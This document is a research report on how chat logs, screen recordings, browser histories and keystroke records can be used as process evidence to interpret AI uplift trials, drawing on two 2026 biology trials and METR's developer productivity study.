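# Interaction logs, screen recordings and keystroke data as process evidence in AI uplift trials

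## What is process evidence, and why does an uplift trial need it?

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. In AI safety, the task usually stands in for part of a harmful project, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and researchers want to know whether AI would make that project easier for someone trying to carry it out. The main result is a score for each group. Process evidence is evidence of how people arrived at those scores, drawn from chat logs, screen recordings, keystroke records and dated records of each step in the task. Researchers use it to support or challenge interpretations of the scores.

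The design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit a group of people, often novices, and assign each of them at random to one of two arms. The AI arm gets one or more AI models, usually on top of the ordinary internet. The control arm gets the internet without AI. Both arms attempt the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who belonged to which arm. Since only chance decided who got the AI, the two groups should be alike on average in talent, schooling and patience, and a gap in scores too large to be luck must come from the assignment. The simplest estimate is a subtraction:

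difference = average score of the AI arm − average score of the control arm

The averages include everyone in the arm they were assigned to, even a member of the AI arm who never opened the AI. Statisticians call the result an intention-to-treat estimate. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to divide performance with AI by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift. The ratio is infinite for a person who could do nothing without AI, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues flag that case for the closest scrutiny.

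*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting senses of the word "uplift": the research institute RAND means any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means a change in performance from one model version to the next. This report mainly uses AISI's sense.

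Uplift trials are slower and more expensive than putting exam questions straight to a model, but a model that answers an expert's question well may be of little use to a novice who does not know what to ask. That is why AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls uplift studies the gold standard for measuring how helpful a model is. AI companies have also tied safety commitments to what these trials measure. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI commits to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic commits to tracking whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction.

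Some decisions already rest partly on such trials. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), notable uplift in Anthropic's own trials on acquiring bioweapons contributed to the stricter safety designation the company gave Claude Opus 4. More recently, Reflection ran a trial with 20 participants before releasing its Beam model, comparing how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The difference was not statistically significant, and the data contained a significant outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, and used the trial as one input to its risk assessment.

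A non-significant comparison among 20 people is weak evidence for that conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials, unlike most behavioural research, should guard more against missing a real effect than against a false alarm, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. They want samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, and they want anyone who reports "no effect" to show that the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. Larger samples and better tests would address errors due to chance, but they would not show how a difference in scores came about, and the same difference can arise in several ways.

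### One score difference, several explanations

In a hypothetical trial, sixty novices are split evenly between an AI arm and a control arm. Each spends two days writing a plan for a laboratory procedure, and graders mark the plans out of 100. The AI arm averages 41 and the control arm 40. The simplest interpretation, which may be correct, is that AI does not help novices with this kind of planning.

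A trial may find little difference between its arms because most of the AI arm hardly used the AI. People who have always searched the web may open the chatbot twice and go back to searching. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, draws on interviews with practitioners, many of whom had seen AI arms use the AI less than the researchers expected. The control arm may also have used AI, on their own phones and against the rules. Together, these two problems can hide most of the AI's effect. Suppose an unaided novice scores 33 and working with AI adds 20 points. If 40% of the AI arm and 35% of the control arm use it, the average scores are 33 + 0.40 × 20 = 41 and 33 + 0.35 × 20 = 40, a difference of only one point.

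A third possibility is that participants in the AI arm used the AI constantly but badly, asking vague questions and unable to tell when its answers were wrong. Some of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* had also seen people rely on the AI so heavily that they forgot they still had the internet. How reassuring this would be depends on the attacker being considered. A novice with only a weekend would probably ask bad questions too, but one with a year would learn to ask better ones. The task itself may also have been flawed. If both arms find a finished plan in a file left on the trial's computers, the AI has nothing to add.

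Now suppose that the AI arm averages 60 and the control arm 40. The same four complications apply if a reader worried about misuse takes this 50% improvement in novices' performance as a measure of danger. Some of them would lead the reader to overestimate the danger, and others to underestimate it.

If some of the control arm secretly used AI, or the AI arm used it poorly, the 20-point gap understates what AI can do. If the task had a shortcut, the gap may greatly overstate it. The marking scheme might also reward length and tidy structure, which chatbots readily produce. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of this as "construct-irrelevant variance", meaning that fluency or verbosity raises scores without any improvement in the skill being measured. Or the model might retrieve the answer key to a published exercise faster than a person with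 a search engine. If the AI arm barely used the AI, something else would have to explain the gap, such as extra effort by people who knew they were in the favoured group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a risk of this sort in their own trial, because there is no placebo for a chatbot.

Recruiting more people does not help researchers choose among these accounts. With six hundred participants instead of sixty, they would estimate the difference to within a point or two, but they would still not know whether it came from the AI, the participants' habits or a flaw in the marking scheme. They have to look at what people did to find out. These worries are common among people who run the trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the method's difficulties, which include participants' very uneven skill with AI and settings where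 the two arms cannot be kept separate.

### Evidence from response processes

Educational testing has had a version of this problem for decades. A pupil can answer a reading question correctly by understanding the passage, by guessing, or by noticing that one option is longer than the others, and the mark is the same each time. The field's answer starts with the concept of validity. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Validity is therefore a matter of degree, and it describes an interpretation of the scores rather than the test itself.

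The *Standards* name five sources for the support, which Sireci and Padilla list as test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. In an uplift trial, evidence from test content would concern whether the tasks cover the hard parts of the harmful project. Internal structure would concern whether scores on related tasks rise and fall together, and relations to other variables would concern whether, for example, people with more biology training do better. Consequences would include what happens when a company releases or withholds a model based on the scores. Process evidence in an uplift trial is evidence from response processes, which concerns whether people reached their scores in the way that the interpretation assumes.

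Ercikan and Pellegrino, in *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (2017), define response processes as the thought processes, strategies, approaches and behaviours of people as they read, interpret and solve a task. Data on these processes are commonly used to detect rapid guessing, since someone who answers a long question within two seconds has not read it, even if the answer is correct. Ercikan and Pellegrino write that such data can also help to check, among other things, whether people understood the task as its designers meant it and whether they used the resources provided in the expected ways. The second check applies almost unchanged to an uplift trial, where the resource is an AI model. They caution that this evidence supports an interpretation "in varying degrees" rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict, and that it can neither replace the other four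 sources of validity evidence nor be replaced by them.

They observed in 2017 that test developers rarely used such data to validate scores. Computer-based testing has since made the data easy to collect, but Zumbo, Maddox and Care object in *Process and Product in Computer-Based Assessments* (2023) that researchers focus on how to collect and model process data and seldom define the process they want to study. Researchers then tend to define it by the tools they have. Those who work with log files think of response processes as keystrokes and response times, those who run interviews think of them as what people say when asked to think aloud, and psychologists lean towards bodily measurements. Zumbo and colleagues distinguish the process, which nobody observes, from the traces it leaves. Inferring the process from its traces needs its own justification, just as an inference from a score does,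 and precise digital timestamps don't provide that justification.

The objection applies to uplift trials because software that logs every message to a chatbot will yield a count of prompts per day even if nobody has decided what the count is for. Forty prompts in an afternoon could come from a participant who is questioning the model shrewdly, or just as easily from one who is stuck and keeps pasting in the same error. The chat log is a process record, a trace of how somebody worked. Prompts per day is a process indicator, a measure computed from the record. The indicator becomes process evidence only when someone uses it to support or challenge a stated interpretation of the scores, such as that the AI arm made serious use of the AI and gained nothing from it.

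### Three questions for an uplift trial

To follow Zumbo and colleagues' advice, researchers first have to say what they want to infer. For an uplift trial, the explanations above reduce to three questions.

**Did participants use the assistance assigned to their arm, and no other?** This question covers adherence (how fully participants did what their arm required) and contamination (AI use by people in the control arm). It also covers quality of use, since a participant can follow every rule and still get little out of a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists contamination and uneven compliance as threats to causal inference. It adds that existing reporting frameworks give no guidance on documenting how participants accepted or modified AI output.

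**Was the strategy one that a real attacker might follow?** Participants are volunteers or paid staff who work set hours on a harmless substitute for the real task. They may reasonably give up at the model's first refusal, or stop at four o'clock because the session is over, while an attacker with a grievance and six months to work might keep going. The trial's causal result may then be sound but not carry over to the threat it was meant to measure.

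**Did a shortcut produce the score?** A trial-specific shortcut is a way to score well that exists only because of how the trial was built and would not help a real attacker. An example is finding the answers to the test questions. A participant who finds a genuine published protocol on the web has not used a trial-specific shortcut, because an attacker could find it too.

### The three trials

Most of the worked examples on these questions come from two biology trials from February 2026 and a software trial from July 2025. In all three, the AI tools were mainly large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

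*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to an AI arm, which had then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a control arm, where firewalls blocked every known AI tool. The tasks used harmless materials to model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. To complete the core workflow, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble two DNA molecules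 and produce a harmless virus.

Four people in the AI arm succeeded (5.2%), as did five in the control arm (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks. The strongest sign of an effect was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of the usual threshold for significance. After seeing the results, the researchers built a model that pools all the tasks. It gives an estimate that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the interval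 again includes no gain.

Researchers have already offered competing explanations for this null result, and the debate centres on the chat transcripts. Hong and colleagues suggest that bench skills may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, and that novices may not know how to get the best out of a model, but they also note that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) put much more weight on the wrong answers in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. They find that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, whereas a 2026 model recommends the right ones. The difference matters for policy because better models may change little if the obstacle was manual skill,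 but if it was bad advice, the null result (5.2% against 6.6%) was reassuring only until models improved.

In a trial by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, conducted entirely on computers, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. The tasks ranged from multiple-choice items to programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, although the abstract words it as "more accurate". Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy corresponds to odds of 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or 18% accuracy. Accuracy with AI was therefore roughly three and a half times accuracy without it. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

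The AI arm did better on seven of the eight task sets, and on three of the four with expert scores it also beat experts working without AI. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices didn't use all the help available. The one task set where the AI arm didn't do better was a long virology problem. The researchers had given both arms the key scientific paper for it, and they suspect that this removed the part of the work where AI would have helped most. The design is also looser than Active Site's, because only the 47 participants with a technical background, who did the programming and long-form problems, were randomly assigned to a condition. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI from one task to the next.

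*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the third trial, which studied whether AI speeds up skilled programmers and did not concern misuse. It is relevant here because of its screen recordings, 143 hours of which the research organisation METR labelled by hand at intervals of about ten seconds. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI, so every developer worked under both conditions. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. This suggests that uplift trials should not rely only on participants' own estimates of how much AI helped.

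The 19% slowdown should not be treated as a current estimate, because developers were using tools from early 2025, chiefly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) gives the 95% interval for the slowdown as 2% to 39% and reports that the direction reversed in a second experiment, begun in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers who returned from the first study and 4% less among new recruits, though both intervals include zero. METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because some developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

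## What do chat logs, screen recordings and keystroke records capture, and what do they miss?

To find out whether participants used the AI, worked as an attacker might, or took a shortcut, researchers depend on the records they arranged to keep. Six kinds of record cover most work on a computer, and each contains a different type of entry.

| Record | What one entry holds | Typical time resolution |
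|---|---|---|
| Server-side chat log | One message, with its text, sender, model and conversation | About a second |
| Browser and search history | One page visit, with the address, the title and the words of any search | About a second for arrival, often nothing for departure |
| Window-focus record | One spell with a given program or website in front | About a second |
| Screen video | One picture of the whole screen | A fraction of a second |
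| Keystroke log | One key press, with its place in the text | Milliseconds |
| Agent action log | One step by an AI agent, such as running a command, with the result | About a second |

A keystroke log can look more complete than it is because its timing is so precise. It is accurate to a few milliseconds, but it records nothing while a participant spends twenty minutes reading a paper.

### Chat logs and browser history

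A server-side chat log is the most direct record of AI use, because the computer that passes messages to the model also stores them. Zhang and colleagues report that participants in the AI arm of Scale AI and SecureBio's trial reached models from several companies through a single tool, which stored every query automatically. The one exception was Gemini Deep Research, a Google product that searches the web and writes a long report. Participants could run it once an hour, and had to export each report as a PDF and upload it themselves. If they forgot, or disliked a report and threw it away, the researchers had no record of it.

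Such a log also covers only the researchers' own system. Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out AI use elsewhere, such as through a personal ChatGPT account. They think it unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for right answers. That is a reasonable argument about motive, but a participant five hours into a hard biology problem may want the answer just to finish. The log also omits text that people delete before sending, and it doesn't show whether they read the reply.

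In Active Site's trial, the record depended partly on what each AI company's product could export. Hong and colleagues used scripts to count users' prompts. They also counted uploaded images, since a photograph of a cell culture may be a novice's best way to ask what went wrong. But the data from Anthropic's Claude did not include uploaded files. The published finding that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image therefore covers only OpenAI's and Google's models, and a participant who sent photographs only to Claude would count among the 40%. Claude accounted for about a quarter of all tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the true share could be noticeably lower. Hong and colleagues cite the 40% when they suggest that participants had trouble getting the most out of the models.

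Browser and search history has the advantage of covering both arms. Search entries preserve the wording of each query, so researchers can follow a novice from a vague question about growing cells to the name of a specific reagent. But the history doesn't show how much of each page the novice read. This problem is worst for video. Participants in both arms of Active Site's trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and one line of history may represent a ten-second glance or a twenty-minute demonstration watched twice.

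Search pages can also contaminate the control group. Google often places an AI-written summary above its results, and the history entry for a search looks the same whether or not the participant read the summary. Active Site blocked these summaries with firewalls. Zhang and colleagues instead told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summary out, but this relied on them remembering to do so at every search.

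### Window time and work away from the screen

Active Site issued laptops and smartphones for use during sessions only. It tracked participants' activity with Veriato, commercial software that employers use to monitor staff, and Webtime Tracker, a browser extension that adds up the time spent on each website. Hong and colleagues list the outputs as application use, active window time, document tracking and screen time. They don't specify whether the tools also covered the phones, which are easier to take to a laboratory bench.

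Window time measures how long a window is in front on the screen, but the person may not be attending to it. A novice who leaves a model's instructions open while pipetting for half an hour accumulates half an hour of AI time. She may be glancing at the instructions before every step, or she may have given up on them. Hong and colleagues label their chart comparing hours on AI models and on websites "active engagement time", but window time alone cannot show that participants were actively engaged.

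None of these tools records the physical work that makes up most of a laboratory trial. In an earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues recorded qualitative observations of how participants dealt with the AI, the internet, the laboratory equipment and one another. An observer can notice that someone has misread a step or is copying a neighbour, which a computer log would not show. But observation is hard to scale. Active Site's trial had 153 participants with up to 39 four-hour sessions each, so observing all of it could have meant watching almost 24,000 hours of work. Active Site relied instead on participants' laboratory notebooks and the dated samples they handed in.

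### Screen video

Screen recordings have fewer gaps than other records of computer work because they work with any program the participant uses. They show a suggestion that pops up in a code editor, a chatbot in another window, and a long reply that the participant scrolls past in two seconds.

The developers in METR's trial recorded their own screens with Loom and submitted a link to the video with each task. They were asked to record every task, but Becker and colleagues report that many did not record small changes they made after another programmer had reviewed their work. The labellers started with the shorter videos so that they could finish as many as possible. They labelled 143 hours, which was 29% of the developers' total working time in the trial. Becker and colleagues then dropped videos in which a developer had broken the ban on AI, videos with faults in more than 10% of their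 length, and videos whose length differed by more than 20% from the working time the developer reported. This left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours, or about 17% of working time.

The last of these filters can discard useful evidence. If a recording is much shorter than the reported time, the developer may have started the recorder late or done a good part of the work off camera, and researchers would want to know about the second. Removing such tasks leaves only the work that developers recorded conscientiously.

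The recordings provided a check on the trial's main result, which rests on times that developers reported themselves. For the tasks where they could compare the two, Becker and colleagues found a slowdown of 24% using the reported times and 25% using the length of the recordings. Biased time reporting is therefore unlikely to explain the slowdown.

Even a complete screen recording doesn't show what a participant does on a second phone. It also gives little indication of whether a participant is thinking or away when the screen is still. METR had separate labels for the two, but the labellers had to choose between them by how the recording looked.

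### Keystrokes

Writing researchers have logged keystrokes for decades. One of their standard tools, Inputlog from the University of Antwerp, records every key press and mouse action, with its time and the window in which it happened. If someone writing a yoghurt recipe types "keep the milk at 37 degrees", stops for six seconds, deletes the number and types 43, the finished recipe contains only the 43, but the log also shows the pause and the deleted number. A paste appears as one entry that adds many characters at once, so researchers can separate text that people composed from text they pasted in.

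The analyst must decide how long a gap counts as a pause. Two seconds is a common choice because shorter gaps often reflect ordinary typing, but a slow typist can exceed two seconds in the middle of a word. Interpreting a pause is even harder. Mariëlle Leijten and Luuk Van Waes, who develop the keystroke logger Inputlog, acknowledge in *Keystroke Logging in Writing Research* (2013) that such fine-grained data are often difficult to connect to the thinking behind them. They recommend combining the log with other methods, such as eye-tracking or asking writers to think aloud.

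In *Process Features in Writing* (2015), Mo Zhang and Paul Deane of the Educational Testing Service examined how keystrokes relate to the quality of the finished text. They computed 29 measures from the keystroke logs of middle-school pupils writing essays, grouped into fluency, editing of single words, editing of longer phrases, and planning. Fluency and planning were related to the marks that human graders gave, but all four groups together accounted for only a limited part of the variation in marks. Keystroke logs therefore seem more useful for studying how a text was written than for grading it.

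No published uplift trial appears to have analysed keystrokes. None of the three main trials reports doing so, although Veriato offers keystroke logging. Keystroke data could help detect a control participant who copies an AI's answer from a private phone, which leaves nothing in the chat log or browser history. She still has to type the answer in, and people tend to type steadily when copying a text but hesitate and revise when composing one. A long, fluent and accurate paragraph from a novice who had barely used the browser would warrant further review, but it would not prove cheating, since she might have drafted it on paper.

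Keystroke logs lose much of their value in the AI arm when software writes the text. A programmer may add ten lines of code by pressing one key to accept a suggestion. The code editor Cursor records how many lines its AI suggests and how many the developer accepts. METR collected these statistics for the 13 developers whose subscriptions it paid for, who accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Developers may still change code after accepting it. In Becker and colleagues' exit survey, 56% of developers reported that they often had to make major changes to code from the AI.

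### When the AI works alone

A chatbot does nothing between messages, but an AI agent can respond to a single message by carrying out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and correcting its own errors. Its action log has an entry for each step. A participant may type one sentence and then nothing for forty minutes while the agent adds two hundred entries. The participant appears from the keystroke log to have stopped working, and the action log records only what the agent did. Researchers can't tell from either log whether the participant was checking the output as it appeared or doing something else.

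In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) estimated working time from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Seven METR staff had produced the transcripts during ordinary work in January 2026, outside any trial. The transcripts did not record how long each person had worked, so METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person was directing several agents. Under this rule, a one-line message counts as ten minutes of work, while fifteen minutes spent reading the agent's code without typing may not count at all.

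The number of messages from humans is also uncertain, because an agent can start other agents and give them instructions that may look just like a person's messages in the log. METR checked 100 random messages from the staff member with the most elaborate set-up and found no obvious errors. The risk of miscounting will be greater where such set-ups are common, and a script that counts "user" messages, like the one Active Site used for its chatbots, would need the same check before being used on agents. METR's analysis also left out work in other tools. Asking people for their hours would not easily solve these problems, because developers in METR's second experiment found their hours hard to report when they did unrelated work while an agent ran.

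### From an entry to an indicator

Researchers apply rules to turn log entries into indicators, as METR did with its ten-minute windows, and every such rule depends on assumptions about how people behave. An invented example illustrates these assumptions. A participant in an AI arm has fifteen minutes to write instructions for making yoghurt at home. The log below merges her chat, window and keystroke records.

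| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Opens the task document |
| 1:00 | Switches to the chat window |
| 2:00 | Sends a prompt asking how to make yoghurt without a machine |
| 6:00 | Copies 600 characters of the reply |
| 7:00 | Switches back to the document |
| 7:10 | Pastes the 600 characters |
| 9:00 | Deletes 150 of them |
| 10:30 | Types 100 characters |
| 13:00 | Types 50 characters |
| 15:00 | Submits the document |

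Three indicators follow by simple arithmetic:

prompt rate = 1 prompt ÷ 0.25 hours = 4 prompts per hour

share of time in the chat window = 6 minutes ÷ 15 minutes = 40%

pasted share of the final text = (600 − 150) ÷ (600 − 150 + 100 + 50) = 75%

The log has no entries from 2:00 to 6:00, which is four of the six minutes she spent in the chat window. Even so, a researcher might conclude that she made serious use of the AI, because she spent 40% of her time with it and took most of her text from it.

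She may have spent the four minutes reading, since a 700-word reply takes about three minutes at an ordinary speed and longer if read carefully. She may have read it quickly and then thought about whether her oven could hold a steady temperature. She may have been waiting for the reply, because this log stores a prompt and its reply under a single time and some models take minutes to answer. Or she may have left to make tea. If she was away for all four minutes, she spent only two of her eleven working minutes in the chat window, which is 18% rather than 40%. The figure also depends on the software's settings, because many trackers stop counting after a period without input. One that stopped after a minute would record three minutes in the chat window, or 20% of the session.

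More records would narrow down what she could have been doing. A separate timestamp for the end of the reply would show whether she was waiting for it, and scrolling would suggest that she was reading. A webcam would show whether she was in the room, but it would intrude considerably on her privacy. None of these records would show what she was thinking, so researchers would have to ask her.

The other two indicators don't depend on the silence in the same way, but they have other weaknesses. The prompt rate is based on a single prompt, so one more would have doubled it. The pasted share would have been zero if she had retyped the reply, even though she would have relied on the AI just as much.

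*From byproduct to design factor* (Goldhammer and colleagues, 2021) covers log data from large international tests such as PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds. It argues that each intended use or interpretation of a process indicator needs validation, meaning a theoretical or empirical justification for what the indicator implies about how the person worked. Designing the task so that the behaviour of interest leaves a clear trace can provide part of this justification. The rest has to come from studies that could prove the interpretation wrong, either by comparing the indicator with other measures or by experiment.

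An uplift trial could use a pilot to test whether time in the chat window measures reading. Researchers could track the eyes of twenty participants and compare the time they spend looking at replies with the time the window is in front. They could also make some replies longer at random. If window time does not rise with reply length, it is probably measuring something else. Both studies would cost little compared with an eight-week laboratory trial.

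The lack of such validation limits what readers can conclude from published results. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used more tokens per session were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and they regard this as evidence that success doesn't simply rise with AI use. They may be right, but a participant can use many tokens just by asking for long answers, so the count may be a poor measure of how much help people received.

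### Whether recording changes behaviour

People who know they are being watched may work differently, which researchers often call the Hawthorne effect. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) reviewed 19 studies designed to measure it, nearly all in health research. Most found some effect, but the studies differed so much that the reviewers could say little about its size or when to expect it. Workplace research is closer to the situation of someone with Veriato on her laptop. A meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves workers' performance, and some evidence that it raises their stress.

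Recording biases the uplift estimate if it affects the two arms differently. If it lowers everyone's score by three points, the difference between the arms stays the same. But if people in the AI arm avoid alarming questions because they know strangers will read their chats, their scores might fall by five points while the control arm's fall by one. The trial would then understate uplift by four points. It could also overstate uplift if people in the AI arm consult the model more dutifully than they would in private.

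The trials offer little direct evidence of how recording affects the people being recorded. METR's outline for its exit interviews included the question "How did time tracking or screen recording affect your working?", but Becker and colleagues give no count of the answers. They report only that developers broadly did not feel significantly inconvenienced or affected by a set of changes that included the recording, the note-taking and, for many, a new code editor. Not every developer was asked every question, and some interviews took place about six weeks after the last task. The developers also believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so their impressions of how recording affected them deserve some caution. Several did say that being in the study had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive.

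METR's recordings also changed behaviour in a more obvious way. Staff reviewed the videos during the trial, and when they saw a developer missing an easy improvement, they occasionally emailed advice on using Cursor better. This made sense for a study of what good tools can do for professionals, but in a misuse trial it would give novices coaching that a real attacker would not have.

Other ways of collecting data can interfere too. Zhang and colleagues had participants submit their best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes. This produced a valuable record of how answers developed, but participants could end a task if they judged they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. The checkpoints therefore influenced how long people kept trying. Without them, someone might have persisted longer or given up sooner.

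Researchers could measure the effect of recording by randomly assigning half of each arm to work with screen recording and half without. But estimating how much recording changes the gap between the arms takes about four times as many people as estimating the gap itself with the same precision. The three trials were far too small for this, but a cheap online task might be enough to show whether the effect is large enough to worry about.

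### Privacy and secrecy

Screen recordings capture a lot that researchers don't need. A video of a developer's own computer may include private messages, passwords or an employer's code. METR's guide for labellers has categories for writing to teammates and for unrelated activities such as watching YouTube. In its instructions to developers, METR promised not to show the videos to people outside the organisation, but reserved the right to watch them for quality control and to analyse them with private language models.

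Active Site avoided some of this by issuing its own devices and limiting their use to study hours. Participants gave written consent, an ethics board approved the protocol, and staff knew participants by random codes and pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf". Pseudonyms protect participants less in a chat log than in a table of scores, because people reveal personal details in conversation. A participant who tells a chatbot where she studies and what her flatmate does may have identified herself. Scale AI and SecureBio told their participants to keep personal information out of their notes, but that rule is easy to forget during a task that lasts hours.

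In the biology trials, the transcripts also contain material that may be dangerous to publish. Active Site's participants used models without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests, and many of the techniques they asked about apply to dangerous viruses as well as the harmless one they worked with. Hong and colleagues have published their preregistration, statistical plan and analysis code, but they don't list the transcripts among the available materials. Zhang and colleagues report aggregate results and leave out operational detail because of this risk. They also had participants agree not to share the test questions, some of which come from unpublished question sets.

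This secrecy conflicts with ordinary scientific practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists transparency, repeatability and verification as one of its five principles, adapted from a set of open-science standards. Outsiders can rerun Active Site's statistics, but they cannot read the chats to judge whether the novices asked poor questions or the models gave poor answers.

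Sharing transcripts with trusted people outside the original team is a partial solution. It allowed SecureBio and RAND to do their later analysis of Active Site's transcripts, but the two organisations had also helped with the trial's design and operations, so their analysis was not fully independent.

Another approach is to publish only aggregates. Anthropic did this with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, using what it describes as a privacy-preserving analysis. Readers cannot check individual sessions, so they have to trust the company's methods. Researchers running an uplift trial could go somewhat further and release the time, length and sender of every message without its text. Anyone could then recompute the prompt rates and look for long gaps between messages, but they would still need the transcripts to judge the quality of the questions.

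## Did the AI group use the AI, and what if some did not?

An uplift trial tests AI assistance only to the extent that the AI arm uses AI and the control arm doesn't. Compliance is never perfect, so researchers have to measure how far each arm departed from its instructions and work out how much that changes the result. Both depend on what counts as using AI. For example, someone who asks a chatbot one question in eight weeks has technically used it, but too little to test what it can do.

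### How much AI each arm used

Participants in Active Site's AI arm used AI heavily on average. Hong and colleagues report 23 prompts per participant per day, about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. The AI arm also ran fewer web searches than the control arm and used the AI models more often than any single website. It is therefore unlikely that most of the arm ignored the AI.

AI use varied widely between people, from almost no tokens to 1.4 million over the whole trial. The top figure is about 36,000 tokens per session for someone who attended all 39. Two of the 77 people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without opening the tools, and the other 75 appear to have used them at least a little. The 40% with no recorded image upload may have missed some of the available help, but they still followed the rules of their arm.

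The published charts give totals and daily rates, so they don't show whether people kept using the AI. Use may have fallen, because the AI arm's belief that the models were helping declined between week 2 and week 8. A participant who relied on the models for two weeks and then stopped using them could have a fairly high total while doing most of the laboratory work without AI.

Hong and colleagues formally define engagement as at least one documented interaction during the trial, which could be a question to an AI model, a web search or attendance at a training event. This criterion can screen out people who never really took part, but a member of the AI arm could meet it without ever using AI.

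Firewalls blocked AI for the control arm during sessions, but participants went home every day to their own phones and computers. The rules forbade them to study the tasks at home or to use AI for help. Active Site asked them whether they had complied in a survey at the end of the trial, or when they withdrew. Sixty-five said they had never used an AI tool, two had used one once, and two had used one occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. There were no data for the remaining seven.

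The published figure of 4 out of 76 in effect counts the seven people who did not answer as non-users. Among the 69 who answered, 5.8% said they had used AI. If all seven of the others had also used it, the total would be 11 out of 76, or 14.5%. Hong and colleagues found that excluding the four who admitted using AI did not change any conclusion.

Participants may also have been reluctant to admit breaking a rule, especially since they were due a bonus for completing the protocol. The wording of the question adds some doubt, because it asked whether they had ever used an AI tool "during the study", without limiting this to the study's tasks. Taken literally, the answers would mean that 65 people, most of them undergraduates, went all summer without using ChatGPT or any similar tool, which is hard to believe of students in 2025. Most presumably thought the question was only about the laboratory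 tasks, but the survey can't confirm this.

In METR's trial, by contrast, developers who were allowed to use AI on a task could choose not to if they thought it wouldn't help, so doing the task without AI didn't break the rules. The 19% slowdown is therefore the effect of being allowed to use AI, whether or not developers used it.

Becker and colleagues report that developers did not use AI in 16.4% of the 44 usable, labelled recordings of tasks where it was allowed. This cannot be quite right as stated, because seven recordings would be 15.9% and eight would be 18.2%. The percentage must reflect a different total, an unexplained weighting or a mistake. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument, but the definition of use matters more. Becker and colleagues counted a recording as "no AI" if the developer never prompted a model, even if the developer used AI autocomplete, which suggests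 code as they type. Developers used autocomplete on the vast majority of AI-allowed tasks, so some of the seven or eight "no AI" recordings probably involved AI.

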